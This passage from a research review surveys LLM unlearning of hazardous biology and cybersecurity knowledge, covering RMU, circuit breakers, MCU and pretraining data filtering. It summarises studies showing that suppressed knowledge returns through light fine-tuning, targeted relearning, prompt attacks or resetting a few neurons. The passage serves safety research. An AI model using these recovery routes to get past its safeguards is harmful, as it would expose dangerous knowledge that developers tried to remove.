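Other teams have found that RMU does more damage to general ability. Yang and colleagues also used Zephyr-7B, but MMLU fell by nine points in their tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5% after unlearning biology from Llama-3.1-8B with RMU. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation*, RMU did as much damage as gradient ascent. RMU's results depend heavily on its settings, and Li and colleagues searched for good settings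 for each model. When a new method beats RMU, the result probably depends partly on how carefully the team tuned RMU.

### What the scrambling does to answers

Dang, Pham and colleagues explain in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* why scrambled activations lead to bad answers. If RMU works perfectly, every word of hazardous text produces the target c·u plus a small random error at the chosen layer. In the two-number example, the activations for two quite different questions might have been (1, 2) and (3, 1) before RMU, but both are now close to (3.6, 4.8). The later layers receive almost the same input whatever the question was, so they have almost no information for working out an answer.

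The model's scores for possible next words split into two parts. One depends only on c·u and is the same for every question, the other depends on the random error, and neither favours the right answer. Dang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would be less confident. To test this, they had Zephyr-7B generate 30 words or word fragments for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP and recorded the highest score at every step. After RMU, these top scores were generally lower and more tightly bunched. This fits the assumption of perfect scrambling, although that assumption is an idealisation.

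The analysis also explains why the choice of layer matters. With c = 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but poorly from layer 11 on. Activations grow longer as text passes through the model, and in later layers they were already longer than 6.5, so training failed to pull them to the target. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length at a multiple of each activation's original length. On Zephyr-7B it lowered WMDP biology to 23.7%, against 28.8% for their own run of RMU, but scored 1.8 points lower on MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

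A score close to 25% is suspiciously low. A person who knew no biology could get 46% on this part of WMDP by picking the longest answer, but Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU. A model that had lost only the facts could still read the options and guess sensibly, so it might do better. The low score suggests that RMU damages the model's processing of the whole subject rather than erasing facts about it. Similarly, when Li and colleagues tried to force hazardous answers out of Yi-34B after RMU, the model produced gibberish.

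If someone can only send questions to the model, gibberish is as useless to them as an answer from a model that lacks the knowledge. Whether the facts are still in the weights matters more when people can change the weights. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their altered models, and the probes did little better than chance, which suggests the knowledge was removed. But they also note that RMU changes only three layers, so it may hide knowledge more than it removes it. In their own test, further training on the cybersecurity forget set brought the knowledge back.

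### Circuit breaking

Three months after WMDP appeared, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. The method aims to interrupt a model once it begins to produce something harmful, however the user got it to start. Users can trick a model into a harmful answer in many ways, but the activations behind the answer should be similar each time, so the method alters those activations.

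Circuit breaking pushes the activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to their original values, so it doesn't need a random target. It measures the angle with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (1, 2), a new activation of (2, −1) has a similarity of 0 and the method stops pushing. RMU's target in the earlier example, (3.6, 4.8), would hardly count as a change, because it is longer than (1, 2) but points almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.98. (With thousands of numbers instead of two, a random direction would rarely be so close to the original.) Zou and colleagues found that this loss balanced safety and general ability better than a random target, and it removes the need to tune c.

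A retain loss again protects harmless text. Training starts with all the weight on breaking harmful activations and ends with the two goals weighted equally. This is harder with models that already refuse harmful requests, because their activations while refusing are not the ones the method needs to break. Zou and colleagues worked around this by training on harmful answers with the requests deleted, so that the model processed the text as if it had already agreed to help.

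Compliance with harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fell by less than 0.1 point. These are good results for compliance, but they don't show that a model no longer knows something. A model could in principle pass a virology exam and still break off when asked for a dangerous protocol.

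O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking directly to knowledge, using the biology forget set from WMDP. It lowered scores on their shortened multiple-choice test slightly more than keeping the material out of pretraining did, but further training on harmless text soon reversed the effect. They also combined it with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to avoid the unwanted behaviour even when an algorithm alters its activations to draw that behaviour out. The combination resisted some kinds of trick prompts better than circuit breaking alone but otherwise performed about the same.

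### Methods from 2026

Newer methods mostly try to fix two faults, that removal damages other abilities and that the knowledge returns easily. Yang and colleagues address the damage, particularly the gibberish. Their method computes free energy from the scores that a model gives to all possible next words. Free energy is low when the model strongly favours some words and high when no word stands out, so it roughly indicates whether the model has an answer. Training raises it for the forget set and keeps it low for the retain set. If an answer has high free energy when someone uses the model, a check replaces it with a polite refusal.

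On Zephyr-7B, this lowered WMDP scores to 25.7% in biology and 27.4% in cybersecurity, with MMLU at 52.6%. In the same comparison, RMU reached similar WMDP scores with MMLU at 49.4%. The new method still lowers MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by six points. The refusal check runs outside the weights, so a person who downloads the model can leave it out, although the changes made in training would remain.

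Other teams limit the damage by restricting how training can change the model. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation* confines the changes to directions that should hardly affect retained knowledge. It reports 27.3% on WMDP biology, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a related idea and beats RMU on both benchmarks in two larger models, though only by a small margin on MMLU.

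Trying to make removal permanent can do more damage to a model's general abilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares four removal methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned until the model scored near chance on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Three of them left the model scoring between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fourth, designed to resist relearning, left it at 41.4%.

Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to resist relearning without that drawback, and began by asking why knowledge returns so easily. When they analyzed Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set, a few dominant directions accounted for nearly all the variation, and many minor directions accounted for the rest. Existing methods changed the model mainly along the dominant directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

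According to their mathematical model, this is because relearning reverses a share of roughly 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T) of a change, where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. If k·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. The same training reverses only 3% for a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula assumes a simplified, linear form of training, so the real figures will differ, but it matches the pattern they measured.

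Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU, therefore subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, which steers the forgetting into the minor ones. Researchers can add it to existing methods, and Xiao and colleagues tried it with three. These were RMU, CIR and MLP Breaking, which resembles circuit breaking but acts on the parts of each layer that are thought to store facts. CIR, introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025), removes the dominant directions from each weight update. To test whether knowledge came back, they unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. Their results for WMDP cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%, were as follows.

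| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With the best combination, retraining recovered only 5.7 points, compared with 17.0 without MCU. On the biology part, the score after retraining was 26.4% with MCU and 29.7% without it, and MMLU stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. When Xiao and colleagues instead removed the same number of directions chosen at random or from the middle of the range, the cybersecurity score after retraining was about 37%, so the gain depends on avoiding the dominant directions.

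Still, MCU contributes less than those recovery figures suggest. Half of the improvement in the gap comes from the starting point, because the model with MCU scored 25.9% before retraining and the one without it scored 20.2%, which is below chance. The final scores, 31.6% with MCU and 37.2% without it, are a fairer comparison. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the final score by less than a point. Most of the resistance came from CIR, which had already lowered MLP Breaking's final score from 55.8% to 37.2%. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning. They leave trick prompts to future work, along with the compression that people often apply to models to run them on cheaper hardware.

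## How removed knowledge returns after further training

A low WMDP score after unlearning can mean that a model has lost the knowledge or only that the knowledge is hidden. Further training helps to tell these apart, because a little training should quickly bring back hidden knowledge, while a model that has lost it would have to learn it again from the beginning. Li and colleagues tested RMU this way by retraining their altered model on the cybersecurity forget set, and the knowledge returned.

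Retraining a model on the forget set to see how quickly the removed knowledge returns has two weaknesses as a test. The retraining may simply teach the model the answers again. It is also hard to say what counts as a quick return, because nobody knows how fast a model that had never learned the material would pick it up. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that such a model is too expensive to train for comparison, so most tests rely on substitutes.

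### Asking about facts the model has not seen again

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids both problems. They retrain a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then ask it about the others. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help with the rest. For example, learning when the Berlin Wall fell doesn't help a model work out the year of the first Moon landing. If the model can now date the Moon landing as well, that date must still have been in its weights.

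The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it is 1949, and a model that learns this and then unlearns it. If unlearning really removes the fact, the model's final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the random variation that all training involves. In symbols,

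I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after ordinary training, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate how much of the removed information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy as a guide. High accuracy on unguessable questions shows that the information is present. If two answers are equally likely and someone with the weights picks the right one 90% of the time, the weights must hold at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to answer each question. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better attack might extract more. Deeb and Roger therefore judge an unlearning method by how well it withstands the best attack anyone can find, and they tried retraining.

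### How much came back

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from it with RMU, with gradient difference, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on harmless material fell by no more than 5%. They split the questions about each kind of fact into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different group held out. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so that the results would not depend on one way of wording the facts.

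| Facts | Where the model learned them | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | More than 88% |
| Exam questions from MMLU, grouped by subject | Pretraining | More than 88% |
| WMDP questions, without those that overlap | Pretraining | More than 88% |
| Made-up birthdays of made-up people | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

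The share recovered is

(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

and both accuracies refer to the held-out facts. Dividing by the retrained original matters because retraining may teach a model something about the format of the test, and that would help the original model too.

Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining. A recovery of 88% then means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%. But a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery of 31%. If you subtract the 25 points for guessing from both scores, the unlearned model has recovered 45.4 of 55 points, or about 83%. The 88% figure therefore slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several training runs, judged on the held-out facts, which slightly favours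 the attack, and they estimated the sampling error in each accuracy at no more than 5.5 points. These effects are much too small to explain the gap between 88% and the 31% that a model with no knowledge would reach in the example.

Deeb and Roger turned up the strength of RMU on the historical dates to test whether the methods had failed to unlearn thoroughly because they had to protect the model's other knowledge. Even when accuracy on harmless material had dropped to 25%, no better than guessing, retraining still brought accuracy on the supposedly removed dates back to a high level. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the altered Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, which rules out the explanation that Deeb and Roger had applied RMU badly.

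A model could also pass the test because it is hard to fine-tune, even though it still holds the facts. *RepNoise*, a method from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make this kind of training difficult. After an extensive search for settings that worked, Deeb and Roger got accuracy as high from fine-tuning a RepNoise model as from fine-tuning the original. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the same research, gives this problem as a main reason for describing the test as a contest with an attacker instead of a fixed procedure. An attacker who meets resistance will try something else, so an evaluator has to do the same.

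### Made-up facts are easier to remove

The birthdays gave a different result. Because the names and dates were random, Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought recovery below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a recovery of at least 25%, so these two methods had removed most of the information. Only RMU left most of it recoverable.

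Deeb and Roger revised this part of their results after first publishing them, and the revision affects how to interpret other research. Many evaluations fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can remove them. This is convenient because researchers know exactly what the model learned and when. But a method can do well on such a test and still fail to remove knowledge from pretraining, which is when a model learns virology. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. However, they tested only one set of invented facts and leave open how far the result extends.

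Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself. When they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, so retraining teaches very little by itself. They then built a model in which the facts were certainly hidden. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep was 82%. Retraining quickly brought the unlearned ones back to 83%. At least for these artificial facts, the test can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

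### Recovery from unrelated text

Retraining a model on text unrelated to the removed subject can restore the knowledge without re-teaching it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues took models that had undergone RMU and fine-tuned them on just ten unrelated examples. This restored most of the hazardous ability that RMU had suppressed. The examples couldn't have contained the answers to a biology exam, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights.

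In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (2024), Hu and colleagues showed that training on a small amount of loosely related public text could also reverse unlearning. For example, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels again recited passages from them word for word after training on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter. Facts about the characters could help a model answer trivia, but could hardly teach it the novels' exact wording. The recited passages are therefore better evidence than correct trivia answers would be that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

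These findings matter even to developers who don't intend to let anyone fine-tune their model, because fine-tuning can reveal weaknesses that users might later find by prompting. A developer who tests only with prompts may miss one that works. Deeb and Roger note that RMU resisted many automated attacks, yet people who wrote their own attacks by hand still got hazardous answers. Che and colleagues argued in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that evaluators should also alter a model's weights or its internal states. They found that the success of such tampering helped to predict the success of prompt attacks they had set aside, and that these estimates usually erred toward overstating the danger.

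*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which cites Che, Łucki, Lynch and others, concludes that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and found that their weaknesses differed substantially depending on whether the further training used material from the removed subject or from elsewhere. A method that resists one kind of training can therefore fail against the other, so a single relearning score is weak evidence of how robust a method is.

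### Why training hides knowledge more easily than it erases it

Unlearning algorithms train a model to change its behaviour or its activations, and hiding a fact can achieve this as well as deleting it. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains why the knowledge then returns so easily. The structure that supports an ability stays in the network after the model stops using it. Fine-tuning reconnects that structure to the output because this takes much less change than building a new one.

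A network with three weights can show the effect. Two of them, a and b, each store one fact, and the third, g, is a gate that carries both facts to the output. The model's score is g × a for one fact and g × b for the other. At the start, a and b are 3 and g is 0.5, so both scores are 1.5.

Suppose we train the network until both scores are zero. Each small step changes a weight in proportion to its influence on the scores. The gate affects both scores and is multiplied by 3 in each, while each store affects only one score and is multiplied by 0.5, so the gate starts out moving 12 times as fast as either store. By the time the gate reaches zero, the stores a and b have fallen only from 3 to 2.98, so the network still holds both facts almost intact even though it no longer shows either.

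Retraining the model on one fact alone until g × a is back at 1.5 then opens the gate to about 0.50, and the score for the other fact rises to 1.48, although the retraining never involved it. If unlearning had erased that fact, so that b was 0, its score would have stayed at 0. The held-out-facts test relies on the same reasoning.

The outcome depends on the starting sizes. With a gate of 3 and two stores of 0.5, the same training would wipe out the stores and leave the gate open. But every fact that passes through a gate adds to the training pressure on it, while each store is changed only by its own fact. If a thousand facts shared that gate, the stores would keep about 98% of their size, even from these starting sizes. Closing a shared gate is the smallest change that suppresses many facts at once, and it is also the easiest to undo.

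Real networks are far more complicated than the example, which also leaves out a constraint from the retain set: harmless text must still pass through even though hazardous text does not. Still, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* points to a similar cause in real models, tracing the failures partly to updates that act on representations the model uses for many other things. One remedy is distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the suppressed one's answers. A network that starts from random weights has no old structure to reconnect, but training one takes much more computation than adjusting the existing model.

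### Inside the altered models

Until recently, most of the evidence that unlearning hides knowledge came from changing a model and observing its answers. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined the individual neurons of models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

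Some of their evidence involves no retraining. In the usual test, a model picks a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Some models had scored close to 25% when picking letters, about what guessing would give, which made the unlearning look completely successful.

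新智元 describes two ways in which the methods hid the answers. Some, including those that looked best on the ordinary exam, taught the model something like a trigger, so that its internal processing goes wrong whenever it reads text about cybersecurity. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the model work out the answer and then suppressed it just before the output. The second approach fits the earlier evidence that unlearning leaves most of a model's layers almost unchanged and has its main effect near the end.

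The changes were also concentrated in few places. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons. With two of the methods, correcting a single overall shift in the internal signals raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The remaining nine models did not rank the right answer first on most of those questions, so they may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may retain it in a form this measure misses. Ranking four given answers is much easier than producing an answer without options, and far easier than writing a working attack. The study therefore shows that traces of the knowledge survive in most of the models, but not that an attacker could use all of those traces.

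Hiding knowledge is also different from refusing to share it. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether undoing a model's tendency to refuse would bring back its biology knowledge. In the only model where the experiment worked properly, a variant of RMU, it did not, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Several other models were too badly damaged for the test to be meaningful. Another had no refusal left to undo, because unlearning had cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero. Unlearning can apparently remove a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep.

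### Microsoft's test with prompts

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a paper from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tests whether prompts alone can recover facts that a model seems to have forgotten. It tests six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about 200 fictional authors and then have it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's answers match the comparison model's, and a score near 1 means that a statistical test finds no significant difference between them.

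Three of the methods, NPO and its relatives SimNPO and AltPO, scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on ordinary questions. RMU was less consistent. The other two methods, which steer the model with prompts without changing its weights, got much worse as the number of authors to forget grew. The team therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights.

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post about the study, describes a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* that attempts to recover the facts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. Unlearning therefore lowered the success rate by 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. The most effective kind of prompt succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice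 questions were the least effective, at 45% to 70%.

That last result agrees with other evidence on multiple-choice tests. Pal found that scores on these tests often overstate the success of unlearning because they don't measure what a model writes when it answers freely, and Shone and Dunlap found that models that failed to pick the right letter still contained answers. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP remain the usual way to report unlearning results, so published scores probably overstate how well many methods work.

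The Microsoft result is striking because invented facts should be easy to remove. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three methods could largely remove made-up birthdays. In the Microsoft study, four methods left most of the made-up biographies recoverable with a prompt. The studies used different methods and measured success differently, so they don't contradict each other, but a good result on invented facts in one study doesn't guarantee the same in another.

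The figures are also easy to overinterpret. The 87.5% is the success rate for a model that has forgotten nothing. The success rate for a model that never learned about the authors would be a helpful comparison, because some attempts, particularly with multiple-choice questions, would succeed by luck. The model is small, so the percentages may not carry over to a much larger one.

However, 何 reports that when the team asked in seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%, recovered anything. This doesn't show that the facts are gone unless the model could answer in those languages before unlearning. The biographies were in English, and a model this small may never have been able to recall them in another language.

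### Do the tests re-teach what they claim to recover?

The strongest challenge to these findings is *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), by Feng, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They argue that some evaluations put substantial new information into a model while testing it. A model whose knowledge had been removed would then relearn it during the test, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been there all along. Many evaluations also depend on spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns that have little to do with the knowledge in question. These flaws can make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

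Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information as possible and should take account of the task people will use the model for. The first principle counts most against the retraining tests of Li and colleagues and of Lynch and colleagues, because their training text contained some of the material they tested. It also counts somewhat against the tests of Hu and colleagues, who used related text that could teach a model part of an answer, though less so where the model recited long passages exactly.

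Deeb and Roger designed their test to meet this objection, and the birthday results show that it can. The evidence is less conclusive for real facts, because there is no model without knowledge of the history dates or the WMDP material to compare against. The test therefore depends on their judgment that the facts reveal little about one another, which is why they removed overlapping questions from WMDP.

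Accidental patterns in the questions are a subtler problem. While retraining on hundreds of questions, a model that had lost every fact could learn to choose the longest answer, then do the same on the held-out questions. This strategy scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so if the original model scored 70%, the strategy alone would produce a recovery of 66%. It may work less well on the filtered questions, and 66% is in any case well below 88%. The historical dates are a cleaner check because every option is a year and none is longer than the others. Recovery there was also above 88%.

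The objection is weakest against the result from Łucki and colleagues, because training on ten unrelated examples adds practically no information about biology. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of answer probabilities adds none at all. Their experiment on individual neurons does copy a few values from the original model, but a few dozen neurons among 460,000 can't carry much information. These studies share few assumptions, and they all find that widely used methods leave a good deal of the knowledge in the weights. The objection is stronger against claims about exactly how much knowledge remains, and against rankings of methods based on how quickly models relearn it.

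Some methods may still withstand retraining. Xiao and colleagues tested their 2026 method with a relearning test of the same design as Deeb and Roger's, and their best combination regained little knowledge. Deeb and Roger warn, however, that a model could pass such a test with all of its knowledge still in place. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

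The test is least informative about skills. It needs facts that are independent of one another, so Deeb and Roger dropped WMDP questions that tested a skill. An ability such as writing computer code can't be split into two halves where relearning one reveals nothing about the other. Much of what a cyberattack requires is this kind of skill, so the 88% figure applies to what a model can recall about attacks and doesn't show how well any method removes the ability to carry one out.

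## Keeping the knowledge out while the model is trained

If a model never learned the hazardous material, fine-tuning has no leftover structure to reconnect, so an attacker would have to teach the model from scratch. Several teams have therefore begun intervening during training instead of on finished models. One method, pretraining data filtering, leaves the chosen material out of the training text. Another, knowledge localisation, lets the model learn the material but steers it into a part of the network that developers can delete afterwards.

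With filtering, the model never acquires the hazardous knowledge, so this is not strictly unlearning. But researchers judge unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the hazardous text, which is what filtering produces. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that other researchers use their filtered models to study unlearning methods. Localisation is closer to unlearning, since the model acquires the knowledge before losing it. Both approaches require a developer to decide before pretraining what counts as dangerous, and correcting a bad decision can mean pretraining again.

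### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. First, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, list telltale terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and a program searched every pretraining document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish text close to bioweapons from ordinary biology and everything else. Because word searches take little computing and few documents reached the classifier, the filter used only 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model.

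The strong version of the filter drops every document that the word list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final phase, which has a higher share of scientific and instructional text. The weak version filters the main phase in the same way but uses the classifier to restore some flagged documents in the final phase, so it removed 4.96% of documents there.

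The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). An unfiltered model trained on the same amount of text scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each WMDP answer separately. The team found no drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

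Filtering's advantage over other safeguards was clearest when the models were trained further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, but filtering remained effective throughout. Fine-tuning on Wikitext, the harmless text that soon undid circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' biology scores. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

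Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and they suggest that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good text to train on. O'Brien later worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the study had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and judged filtering insufficient for open-weight models.

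The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the forget set with errors, once subtly enough to fool a non-expert and once drastically, and the team mixed the results into the final phase of pretraining. This did not convincingly make the models more resistant, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of the rise in scores during a fine-tuning attack may reflect familiarity with the subject's vocabulary rather than knowledge useful to an attacker.

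Anthropic found a much smaller effect in a study published the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1.) Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so they used a far smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

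Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. The model's scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a stronger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the effect.

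Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier does not always filter training data better. When Sonnet double-checked the small classifier's choices, the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done well.

### Filtering word by word

A document filter keeps or drops each document whole, but models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter that removed every fragment of hazardous knowledge would also have to discard a lot of harmless text.

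*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a finer method, in which a classifier labels each token and the model is not trained to predict the flagged ones. One variant, loss masking, leaves flagged tokens in the text as context. The other, removal, replaces them with a placeholder so the model never sees them. The team could not afford models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

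The team measures how little medicine a filtered model has learned by its "compute slowdown". They take the model's loss on medical text, meaning how badly it predicts that text, and estimate how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means the ordinary model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered one. For the largest models, the slowdown was roughly 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

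These numbers look dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as computing grows. A common approximation is

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the computing used in training, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. If β were 0.1, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss about 2.4 times the unfiltered model's. A 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 1.4 times as high.

The same formula shows why the effect grows with size. As computing increases, a filtered model improves at medicine more slowly than an ordinary one because it has little medical text to learn from, so its exponent for medicine, β′, is smaller than β. Setting the two losses equal gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − β′/β). If β′ were half of β, using 100 times as much computing would make the slowdown 10 times as large.

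The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the trend. The computing needed to train these models grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model in the series used about 1/870 as much as the largest. An ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any in the series, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the measured range.

Other tests also showed a large loss of medical knowledge. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They lost a little knowledge of biology and none in subjects further from medicine. Models trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model when answering health questions in their own words. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers.

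To test relearning, the team fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. Document filtering's lead over RMU was much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. The experiments differ in subject, model size and the method filtering was compared with, so the size of filtering's advantage is less certain than its direction. For every method, relearning took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, and this share fell most steeply for RMU.

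After brief refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones. This is evidence against some researchers' worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot recognise the questions it should refuse. The team thinks the training worked because a model can easily tell text like its training data from text unlike it. But models trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

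### When the labels are wrong

Every filter depends on labels, and nobody can check hundreds of millions of documents by hand. The token classifier learned from labels made with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into features people can describe, such as references to health. The classifier disagreed with about 11% of those labels. When the team flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

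A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything even slightly suspicious, which catches more of the target material but also discards harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter O'Brien and colleagues used catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that large models can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. In its experiments, though, more aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas.

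### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

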